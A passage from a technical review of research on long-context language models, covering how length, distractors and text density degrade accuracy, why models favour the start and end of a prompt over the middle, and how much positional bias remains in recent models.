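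Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark that hides the needed documents among others. The largest gain from recitation was 4 points, from 68.4 to 72.4 percent, on the harder task at 32,000 tokens. On that task the gain was 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.2 at 128,000. Between those two lengths, the score fell 8.0 points with the ordinary method and 7.8 with recitation. Recitation made GPT-4o slightly better at every length on the harder task but hardly slowed its decline, probably because the first of the method's two calls still has to find the right documents in the long prompt. Du and colleagues say that the method depends on accurate retrieval.

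### Same length, different text

The opposite approach keeps the length fixed and changes the filler text. Liu replaced the neutral filler with statements of the same form as the target, each giving a secret code for some noun. Accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11 and 21 percent, and Liu concludes that competing statements do much more harm than length does.

Almost all of the measured damage came from statements that gave a different code for the same noun. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a conflicting statement, the models were right 97 to 100 percent of the time, however many similar statements surrounded the target. With at least one conflicting statement, accuracy was 25 to 52 percent. But nothing in these statements marks one code as the true one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. In the engineering firm's task, the correct result would be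 to notice that the codes conflict. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that length does little harm in simple look-ups than to the claim that distracting text does the harm.

Gao and colleagues avoided this ambiguity. Their hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that shared keywords with the question, and they removed any that contained the answer. They filled 128,000 tokens with a mixture of these and weaker filler. Most of the damage occurred while the proportion of hard distractors was still low. In one set of questions, 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in performance had occurred by the time hard distractors made up a tenth of the filler. Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B fit the softmax arithmetic. In its retrieval heads, each hard distractor token received on average about 340 times the attention weight of a token of repeated filler.

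The same paper also contains some of the best evidence that length itself does harm. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens, of which a fifth were hard distractors and the rest random Wikipedia passages, and removed only random passages. In a second run, they reversed the proportions and removed only hard distractors. Performance improved by nearly the same amount in both runs until 47,000 tokens were left. All of the roughly 26,000 tokens of hard distractors remained in the first run, so removing unrelated text helped by itself. Attention alone does not easily explain this, at least if random passages draw as little attention as repeated filler does. The results diverged only near 27,000 tokens, when the second run had almost no hard distractors left.

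*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test with 20 passages of 50 words each. Phi-2, a small open model, gave exactly the right answer 52.5 percent of the time when given only the relevant passage. Adding 19 hard distractors cut that to 24.5 percent, and swapping 15 of them for unrelated passages of the same length raised it to only 30.5 percent. With the same swap, Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered 4.5 of the 29.5 points it had lost, and none when the passages were 80 words long.

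Four hard distractors remained in the prompt, a fifth of all the passages. On the curve that Gao and colleagues found, that share is enough to cause most of the damage, so we can't conclude that distractors cause only about a fifth of the loss and length the rest.

### Chroma's tests on 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, covers more models than any of these studies, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells software for retrieving relevant text, so it benefits if customers believe that short, selected prompts beat long ones. But it published the code, so others can repeat the tests. Most of the results are given as charts rather than exact figures.

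Most of the tests put one sentence containing the answer (the "needle") into a collection of essays or scientific papers. Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote eight needles for each question and measured how close each was to the question in meaning. In short prompts, the models did well even with the loosest matches. As the prompts grew, accuracy fell faster for loose matches than for close ones. In a long prompt, a model would then be more likely to miss a passage in the firm's report containing "the river crossing" than one containing the bridge's name.

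Chroma attributes the decline to length because the needle and the question stayed the same throughout. That goes a bit too far, because longer prompts also contained more text on the needle's topic. Chroma had deliberately chosen needles that matched a main topic of the surrounding text.

For another test, the researchers wrote four distractors. The needle was a classmate's advice to write every week, and one distractor gave a professor's advice to write every day. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. Claude models often responded to the ambiguity by saying that they could not find an answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one. Distractors lowered accuracy more in longer prompts, so no fixed share of the loss can be attributed to them.

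Putting all the surrounding sentences in random order improved performance across all 18 models. This is surprising because one would expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. The prompt had the same length and the same sentences in both cases, so neither length nor the amount of similar text explains the improvement. Chroma offers no explanation.

Chroma also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with trimmed versions of about 300 tokens. On 306 questions, every model did much better with the trimmed version. Letting models reason first helped with both versions but did not close the gap. The gap reflects the combined effect of greater length, distractors and having to find the relevant parts. The trimmed versions relied on labels that identified those parts in advance, so a program that has to select passages without knowing the answer will do worse.

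In the last test, models had to copy a text made of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word among the repetitions. Every model got worse as the text grew, and Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input, typically at around 500 to 750 words. The task requires no retrieval and very little comprehension, but it can't isolate the effect of input length either, because the output grows with the input and thousands of identical words make it very hard to keep one's place.

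### How much a text packs into the same length

A token count also doesn't measure how much information the tokens contain. In *Dense Contexts Are Hard Contexts*, Dettori, Boffa and colleagues (2026) study lexical density, the rate at which a text introduces distinct information. They gave open models with 9 to 685 billion parameters three retrieval tests of the same length, about 12,000 tokens, and controlled the target's position. Models that were nearly perfect on sparse text fell below 60 percent on denser text. The tests may differ in other ways, so the researchers also varied the density within each test. Reducing it generally restored performance.

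*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) reports a similar effect in a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which was asked to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of random words. It succeeded 92 percent of the time when the list had 26,000 words in about 128,000 tokens, but only 10 percent when the list had 60,000 shorter words in the same number of tokens.

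Density is hard to separate from distraction. A text with more distinct statements has more that could match the question, and a longer word list has more places to search. A summary of the firm's report could have the same problem if it fits the same facts into fewer tokens.

### Scores of recent models

Simple look-up tests no longer distinguish well between models. In *MISA* (2026), a paper on more efficient attention, DeepSeek-V3.2 finds a planted fact with near-perfect accuracy in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, wherever the fact is placed. In *HELM Long Context* (2025), Mai and Attia compared ten models on harder tasks, including summarizing novels and handling conversations with several near-identical requests. They capped the inputs at 128,000 tokens, although the models accepted between 300,000 and 10 million.

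The word-list benchmark of Jain and Velingker is much harder. Its random lists are about 128,000 tokens long, and its real documents are up to 365,000. The near-misses in the table are ordered runs with one pair of words swapped. All scores are percentages. The models were set to high reasoning effort and limited to 16,000 tokens of output.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
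| Random words: find an ordered run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| The same, with eight scattered near-misses | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with the near-misses grouped near the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Random words: find the longest ordered run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Real documents: find an ordered run | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| The same, with scattered near-misses | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| The same, with grouped near-misses | 93 | 68 | 56 |

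Eight near-misses reduce the search's success rate to almost zero when they are scattered through random words, but do no harm when they are grouped near the target. Softmax alone wouldn't predict this difference, since a similar token takes its share of attention wherever it is. Jain and Velingker suspect that a group forms a conspicuous region, which the model can search carefully. Scattered near-misses did far less damage in real documents, so the drop to almost zero is partly due to the artificial lists.

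These scores depend on the output token limit as well as on reading ability. The most common cause of failure was running out of output tokens, and GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62 to 92 percent with a limit of 128,000. The three companies have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the table probably understates what the best models can now do.

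### Dividing up the loss

Length by itself does very little harm when a model has to look up a plainly stated fact among unrelated text. Small models can do this at 32,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2 can do it at 128,000.

Length matters more when a model has to reason with what it finds. In the eight rows from Llama and Mistral, both 2024 models, essays lower scores by 41 points on average. Replacing the essays with spaces removes about two fifths of that loss, and moving the evidence next to the question removes another quarter. In this study, length itself accounts for at most the remaining third, and probably less if spaces do harm of their own. In the commercial models, 30,000 spaces lower scores by at most 7 points, apart from Claude's odd result on exam questions.

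In these experiments, a few good distractors can do more harm than any amount of neutral text, but how much harm they do depends on the length, the task and how the distractors are spread out. The evidence on density is newer and shows a large effect, which may itself be due to distraction. There is no test of a current frontier model on a reasoning task that uses ordinary unrelated text at several lengths and always keeps the evidence next to the question.

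The firm's report is a bad case on most of these counts because it is long, full of distinct figures and written in one style throughout. Sileo's *Logic Haystacks* tested something close to the firm's task by asking models to find the evidence for a contradiction in uniform text, among distractors that are hard to tell from that evidence. Performance was already falling sharply at 128 sentences, which at the test's average sentence length is roughly 1,600 tokens, or four of the firm's 600 passages. A short assembled prompt can therefore still fail, especially if the harness picks distant passages by similarity and fills the prompt with passages about the nine other bridges.

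## Why are the start and end of a context favoured over the middle?

When researchers move one relevant passage through a long prompt, a model's accuracy often follows a U-shaped curve. Accuracy is high when the passage is near the start (primacy) or the end (recency) and lower in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". The transformer's design partly explains this. The causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the end of the context, and residual connections preserve what the last tokens contain. Positional encodings and training data also affect the shape of the curve.

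### Three tokens and two layers

A model with random weights can't yet match queries to keys. Its raw attention scores are all nearly equal, so softmax gives every visible token nearly the same share. Under the causal mask, token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives about half its attention to each of the first two tokens, and token $i$ spreads its attention about evenly over tokens 1 to $i$.

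Take a context of three tokens and follow the last one, since the model predicts the next token from its vector. After one layer, that vector is an equal mixture of all three tokens. In the second layer it averages again, but over vectors that are now mixtures themselves. The first is still pure token 1, the second is half token 1 and half token 2, and the third contains a third of each. Token 1's influence on the result is therefore

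$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{11}{18}$$

Token 2 gets 5/18 and token 3 gets 2/18. These shares don't depend on the tokens' content. Token 1 gets the most because it is in every average, while token 3 is only in its own.

Now add a residual connection, so that half of each token's new vector is its old vector and the other half is the average. After two layers the influences are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, which is already a U. It doesn't survive for long, though, if the layers keep mixing in the same proportion:

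| Layers | Attention only | Half passes straight through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.56, 0.24, 0.20 |

By the fourth layer, influence falls from the first token to the last. After 24 layers, the first token would have 99.8 percent of it.

### A formula for long contexts

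Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the same averaging for contexts of any length. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the context, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let $H$ be the number of layers. With attention alone, the influence on the last token has the density

$$\rho(x) = \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

With one layer this equals 1 everywhere, so no position has an advantage. With two layers it is $\ln(1/x)$, because the token at position $j$ has a share of $1/i$ in the average of every later token $i$, and adding up $1/i$ from $j$ to the end of the context gives roughly $\ln(1/x)$. The same kind of sum produced the logarithms in Xiang's bound on forgetting. Each further layer repeats the summation.

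The bias grows quickly with the number of layers. The first tenth of the context, passages 1 to 60 in the firm's report, supplies 10 percent of the influence with one layer, 33 percent with two, 60 percent with three and 80 percent with four. With 24 layers, more than half would come from the first ten-billionth of the context, which in practice means the first token.

Residual connections add a second term. If each layer takes a share $\alpha$ from the average and passes $1-\alpha$ straight through, the density becomes

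$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The $\delta$ stands for a spike at the last token, whose content can pass through all $H$ layers without averaging. In the sum, $r$ is the number of layers in which a signal goes through the average. Tokens in the middle have neither the spike nor the many routes open to the earliest tokens.

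How closely this resembles a U depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 24 layers, 2,048 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the last token has about 350 times the influence of the token halfway through the context. With $\alpha = 0.5$, those two tokens have about equal influence, and the start has far more influence than either.

Apart from the spike, the formula depends only on the fraction $x$, not the number of tokens. A prompt of 4,000 tokens would therefore have the same slope from start to middle as one of 240,000. The last token's lead over the middle would be smaller in the shorter prompt by a factor of 60, because its pass-through share is fixed while fewer tokens split the rest.

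### Before and after training

To test the formula, Chowdhury measured how strongly the output at the last position responds to a tiny change in each input vector. The first model tested was Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, using random weights and a context of 2,048 tokens. The measured curve was a lopsided U, and its ranking of positions matched the theory almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). Untrained GPT-2 models had a similar curve, so a model can have this bias before any training.

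Across 200 texts, influence in the trained Qwen2-0.5B still followed a U-shaped curve over the context. The recency advantage was spread over the last 10 to 15 percent of the context, rather than concentrated at the last token as it was before training. When Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents, the trained model also showed sharp peaks of influence at the joins, while the untrained model did not.

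The ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 100 before training and 1,000 afterwards. Chowdhury takes this as evidence that ordinary training leaves the architectural valley in place. The valley does remain, but the starting bias can't by itself explain why it became ten times deeper. Training must have added to it, which makes sense because the next word usually depends most on the words just before it.

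Chowdhury suggests that the bias also slows its own correction, because positions with little influence on the output get a weak training signal. In a short experiment consistent with this, the valley grew deeper relative to the end of the context over 100 training steps from random weights. But those steps covered only about 200,000 tokens, far too few to predict the effect of full training.

### Why deep models don't collapse onto the first token

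A year earlier, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had proved a more general result for networks without residual connections. The theorem allows unequal attention shares and requires only that the query and key weights stay bounded and the value transformations don't grow without bound.

We can trace information backwards through the layers from the last token. At each layer, the trace either stays at the same token or moves to an earlier one, because the mask rules out later tokens. Once it reaches token 1, it can only stay there. Since softmax gives every permitted token a nonzero share of attention, some of the trace reaches token 1 at every layer. As the number of layers grows, token 1's influence tends to 100 percent, whatever the text contains. Layers with short-range attention slow this down but don't prevent it.

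This predicts primacy but no recency, and real models with dozens of layers don't behave that way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) added the residual connections back. Older methods for tracing influence assumed a fixed, even split between the residual connection and attention, which fails in deep networks for the reason shown in the three-token table. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead estimated each layer's split from the sizes of its residual and attention vectors as the model processed text.

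They then compared the predicted influence of each position with the measured influence in ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They measured error as the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the context length. Across the 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average error was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with the half-and-half split and 0.09 with the estimated splits. Most of these tests used only 256 tokens, but at 2,048 tokens the errors were still between 0.04 and 0.16.

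The fit is good, but some of it is not purely structural. The splits come from trained models, so they include the effects of training. For five of the models, the researchers could remove all content from the attention scores and keep only the mask and a fixed penalty for distance. For the other five, which use RoPE, they had to average the attention patterns over real text, and those patterns are partly learned.

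An intervention gives better evidence that the split matters. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the attention output in every layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. They predicted in advance whether the influence of the first and last tenths of the context would rise or fall, and got the direction right in all 24 cases. Four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero, and most were smaller than predicted.

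The same paper contains a three-token counterexample to the idea that causal attention must produce a U. If the last token gives 98 percent of its attention to the middle one, and the middle token mostly keeps its own content, the middle can end up with 84 percent of the influence. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a continuous version of the network. In their analysis, the mask can amplify early positions, and residual connections can carry an existing advantage of the last positions through the layers, but neither has to produce a U. They could prove an advantage at both ends only under extra conditions.

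Measurements from inside trained models also count against a theory based on the mask alone. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, slid a ten-word window over various texts in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, and measured how much each position's vector at each layer contributed to the next-word prediction. In the early layers, the last fifth of the positions held 30 to 40 percent of the importance, compared with 20 percent under an even spread. The first fifth held somewhat more than 25 percent in two of the models. The mask-only theory predicts that the first position would hold nearly all the importance in a deep network without residual connections.

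Rahimi and colleagues also found that recency grew from layer to layer while primacy faded. This is consistent with what Wu and colleagues predict. Early-layer vectors have the most averaging ahead of them, so primacy should be strongest there. Late-layer vectors have few layers left in which to pass anything on, and after the final layer only the last token's vector matters for the prediction. The profiles were almost identical when the researchers scrambled the words, which supports the view that they depend more on the model than on the text.

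### Positional encodings

Many accounts attribute recency bias to the way models encode position. The clearest case is ALiBi, the fixed distance penalty used in five of the models that Herasimchyk and colleagues tested. It subtracts $m$ times the distance between two tokens from their raw attention score, so a token's attention weight falls exponentially with distance.

Over several layers this competes with the causal mask. Wu and colleagues count the routes by which information can travel a distance $d$ through the layers. More distant tokens have more routes, but each route carries a larger penalty. After $t$ further layers the influence is proportional to

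$$\binom{t+d}{d}\,e^{-md}$$

and it peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m - 1)$. With $t = 24$, a strong penalty of $m = 0.8$ puts the peak 20 tokens back, while a weak one of $m = 0.01$ puts it about 2,400 tokens back. Adding layers moves it further towards the start. A penalty that favours nearby tokens in every single layer can thus favour quite distant ones in the network as a whole.

RoPE, the rotation method that most current open models use, has a much weaker effect of this kind. Wu and colleagues found a gradual decay when they assumed a model relies on the slowest rotations. In an untrained model RoPE has essentially no effect, because rotating a random query or key gives another random vector. Chowdhury confirmed this by removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2-0.5B, which left the curve almost unchanged.

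Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the attention patterns, any positional encoding that favours recent tokens shifts influence towards the end of the context. Such an encoding can't explain why models also favour the start, since it works against early tokens. Chowdhury also argues that efforts to flatten the decay in positional encodings misunderstand the problem, but that conclusion is too strong to draw from random weights, because trained models do use position in their attention scores.

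### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, the initial tokens described earlier, are a popular explanation for primacy. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) examined models that process an endless stream of text and must drop old tokens to save memory. Keeping just four initial tokens was enough to restore performance, while keeping one or two was not. The paper's tentative explanation is that the models had not seen a consistent first token in training and so had learned to use several.

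Sinks seem distinct from the primacy in the averaging argument, although Chowdhury calls the geometry their true origin. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that sinks appear only after effective training on enough data. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly in every layer and still gives the first token the most influence overall. The mask may explain why the first token is a convenient sink, since every later token can attend to it, but the model learns to use it as one during training.

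The 2024 paper describes sinks as similar to a bias in the keys that stores surplus attention and may contribute nothing to the values. In its experiments, sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters that replaced softmax with a function whose shares don't have to sum to 1.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they stop the model from mixing its tokens too much. A head that sends most of its attention to a nearly empty vector changes the current token very little. If they are right, sinks might weaken the primacy that comes from repeated averaging, because each layer would average less. None of these studies tested that directly.

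### What training asks for

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) treat the U-shaped pattern as something a model learns because training rewards it. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on tasks from human memory research, using lists of 64 random nouns.

In one task, the models had to repeat a whole list in any order. All three learned this almost perfectly and tended to begin with the first items. In another, they had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and they became better at items near the end. When the researchers trained models on both tasks together, the accuracy of the GPT-2 models formed a U, higher at both ends of the list than in the middle. The Llama model's accuracy stayed almost flat, though it tended to start its answers from either end of the list. A task in which models filled in missing symbols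 gave similar results, again with a much smaller U for Llama.

Recency here follows directly from asking about the end more often. Primacy is more surprising, because the first task values every item equally, but it seems to depend on the architecture. An older kind of network that also reads from left to right showed the same preference for the start, while T5, which reads its whole input without a causal mask, did not. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted the attention layers with the strongest sinks. This damaged recall of the whole list, most of all for its first item, but had no significant effect on the second task, recalling the last few items. Disrupting whole layers is a blunt method, but that second result makes it unlikely that the models were simply broken.

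Wu and colleagues obtained a compatible result with small attention-only networks that had to look up one of eight labelled items. The networks favoured both ends over the middle only when the correct item had been first in some training examples and last in the rest. They did not do so when the correct item could be anywhere in training, or when it was always first, always in the middle or always last. Without a positional encoding, the causal mask let the networks learn to favour the first position but not the last.

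These experiments show that training can create a U-shaped pattern, but the researchers chose the training demands that created it. Wu and colleagues point out that whether ordinary text makes similar demands is still an open question. It seems plausible, since the next word depends heavily on recent ones and documents often state important things at the start. The learned and structural explanations also overlap, because in both sets of experiments the architecture made some preferences much easier to learn than others.

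### From influence to correct answers

The structural theories predict how strongly each position affects the vector or output at the end of the context, but not how often a model will answer correctly. Chowdhury states this limit, as do Herasimchyk and colleagues, who leave the link to retrieval for future work.

The gap matters because these influence curves average over ordinary tokens, most of which are unrelated to the next word, whereas retrieval depends on whether one particular token matches the query. In a single head, a token whose raw score is 7 higher than its neighbours' gets about 1,100 times their attention weight, which is roughly the whole difference between peak and trough in the trained Qwen2-0.5B. A well-matched passage in the middle can therefore overcome a large positional handicap, but a vague match is less able to. In the firm's report, position might matter little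 for a passage that names the bridge and much more for one that only mentions "the river crossing".

Further training can also reduce the disadvantage of the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B model through additional training on long texts. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was at first especially bad at predicting an answer whose source lay between 30 and 80 percent of the way through. With more training, its prediction error fell substantially for sources in the middle. The model kept its causal mask and residual connections, so the same basic design can have a large disadvantage in the middle or a much smaller one.

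## How much does position still matter in current models?

The best-known evidence that models use information in the middle of a prompt less well comes from tests of models now several generations old. In *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that answered it. They added 9, 19 or 29 passages that a search program ranked as relevant but that didn't contain the answer. Then they changed the answer passage's position in the prompt and kept everything else the same. A prompt with 20 passages had about 3,000 tokens, an eightieth of the length of the firm's report.

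The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, depending on where the answer passage stood.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

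GPT-3.5-Turbo got 56.1 percent of questions right with no passages, which is better than it did with the answer in tenth place. But the effect varied a lot even in 2023. Two of the four models had gaps of less than five points, and LongChat's accuracy fell as the answer moved back from first place and hardly recovered. GPT-4, tested on 500 questions, was more accurate than the others but still had a U-shaped curve.

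The question came after the passages in these prompts, so the causal mask prevented the model from using it while processing them. Putting the question both before and after the passages hardly changed the curve. But in a simpler task, looking up a random code in a list of 300, the same change raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at its worst position from 45.6 to 100 percent.

### The same test on newer models

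*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage test on eight newer models, with 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of five positions when the models answered without a long reasoning phase.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
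| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Some of these gaps are hard to tell from zero. The difference between the best and worst of five scores can't be negative, so even a model with no position bias would have a gap. If one answer in ten changed between any two positions for reasons unrelated to position, the expected gap with 500 questions would be about 2.3 points. GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English could easily be noise. But Li and colleagues report that most of the curves are still U-shaped. Chance wouldn't produce that shape in model after model, so a small bias probably remains.

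The other 19 passages in this test came at random from the same dataset, so they were much easier to rule out than search results. That probably isn't the whole reason for the smaller gaps, since Liu, Lin and colleagues also tried random passages in 2023 and still found lower accuracy when the answer was in the middle.

When Li and colleagues then let DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reason at length before answering, both models' curves became more even. They looked at 65 questions on which reasoning had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 38 percent, the model without reasoning had failed to sort out conflicting passages, and in another 28 percent it had not cited the most relevant passage.

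### A maths problem among other maths problems

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found far larger effects from moving the task itself. The model had to solve a school maths problem placed either at the end or in the middle of the prompt, with 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text around it. The filler was similar maths problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, or unrelated encyclopedia and news text.

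The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of about 64,000 tokens. The last four rows are the newer models.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
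| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | not tested |

Three of the four newer models performed about as well in the middle as at the end when the filler was worked solutions, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points at every length when the filler was unanswered problems.

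To check whether the models could still solve the problem, Zhang and colleagues left it in the middle and added a second copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal score for the end position. Putting two copies in the middle helped much less consistently. Kimi k2.5 rose from 40 to 92 percent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose only from 68 to 72, and Qwen stayed at 4. At 64,000 tokens, with worked solutions as filler, the copy at the end fully or almost fully restored the scores of two of the four models that needed it and left the other two 10 and 12 points short.

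Among the five older models, 76 percent of the wrong answers for the middle position were the correct answer to one of the filler problems. At the end position, the figure was 22 percent, which is a rough guide to how often small whole numbers match by coincidence. In one condition, all of Qwen's wrong answers matched the last worked solution in the prompt, apparently because it repeated the result it had read most recently.

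### Did the models know which problem to solve?

The size of these drops depends on how clearly the prompt identified the problem to solve, and Zhang and colleagues don't give its wording. The wording matters most when the filler consists of unanswered problems. If a prompt contains 50 unanswered problems and nothing marks the 25th as the one to solve, no reader could know to solve it. The target is much clearer when it comes at the end of the prompt, because people usually put their question last.

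The scores suggest that the prompts contained some cue as to which problem to solve. At 8,000 tokens, the four newer models solved the right problem 44 to 78 percent of the time when it was in the middle. School maths problems are short, so dozens of others must have surrounded it, and the models would almost never have picked it at random. But the cue may have been weak, which would also explain why a copy of the problem at the end worked so well, since it gave the models an obvious problem to answer.

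Output lengths also fit this reading. In the middle position, wrong answers that matched the filler tended to occur where models reached their output limit more often, as they would if they had started solving the filler problems one after another. Raising the limit changed accuracy by no more than 6 points in the retested models, so the limit itself wasn't the cause.

Zhang and colleagues think the copy test is consistent with a positional explanation, but they concede that distractor interference might describe the effect better when the filler is unanswered problems. Distractor interference seems to fit the evidence better. With unrelated text as filler, three of the five older models stayed within 4 points of their end score at every length. MiMo-v2-Flash went from losing 88 points to gaining 2 when only the filler changed. Position evidently mattered for this model mainly when other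 text in the prompt resembled the task.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies mostly measure different things. Li and colleagues put the question last and hid a passage among unrelated ones, while Zhang and colleagues hid the question itself. Zhang and colleagues' condition with unrelated text is the closest match to the 20-passage test. On that comparison, the studies roughly agree that Qwen 2.5-7B has a serious problem with position, GLM-4.7-FlashX may have a moderate one, and the other three models have hardly any.

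Length alone doesn't explain these losses. Twenty encyclopedia passages probably come to a few thousand tokens, so the maths prompts were longer, but the newer models already lost 20 to 56 points with unanswered problems at 8,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash scored 22 percent in the middle position at 8,000 tokens, 76 percent at 32,000 and 4 percent at 64,000, a pattern that a steady effect of length can't produce.

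The two studies differ more sharply on reasoning. Li and colleagues call reasoning models almost immune to position bias. In the maths test, three of the four newer models reasoned before answering, yet they lost 18, 34 and 54 points at 64,000 tokens with unanswered problems. However, Li and colleagues tested reasoning only on DeepSeek models, and the two DeepSeek models had the smallest losses in that maths condition. DeepSeek's models or easy passages may therefore explain the near-immunity more than reasoning in general does.

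The maths study also used only 50 problems per condition, so one problem is worth 2 points, and a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. In one condition, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for the middle rose from 76 to 90 percent when the researchers drew a different random sample. Noise of this size can't explain a loss of 50 points, but it makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss of 4 and GLM-5.1's gain of 2 indistinguishable from no change.

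Small changes in a prompt can also create or hide a bias. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested small, older models with the answer passage in ten different positions. On 200 questions, changing the prompt template cut a transformer's advantage when the answer was at the start rather than the middle from 7.0 points to 0.5. They also tested a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. It gained a 10.3-point advantage at the start only when they repeated the question before the passages. These shifts are larger than most of the gaps Li and colleagues found between positions, so two careful studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because their prompts differed.

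### When the task is to choose

Position may matter least for looking up an answer, because one passage clearly matches the question. Li and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions, always putting the correct option in the same position. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese, depending on which position they chose.

The bias can be extreme when many items are about equally good. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models had to choose promising candidates from a long list of steels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions. Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list but still favoured certain stretches. Splitting the list into small batches spread the choices much more evenly across it. So if the firm asks for "the most important conflicts" in one prompt of 600 passages,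 the answer may consist largely of conflicts from the first chapters.

Models don't always do worst in the middle of a document. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, they did worst there when they had to deal with missing words or paragraphs, but most did best there when they had to fit a missing sentence into a document. The researchers suspect that the models were relying on overlapping words and simple connectives in the middle, so a high score there doesn't necessarily mean they understood the text.

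### How the bias changes as the window fills

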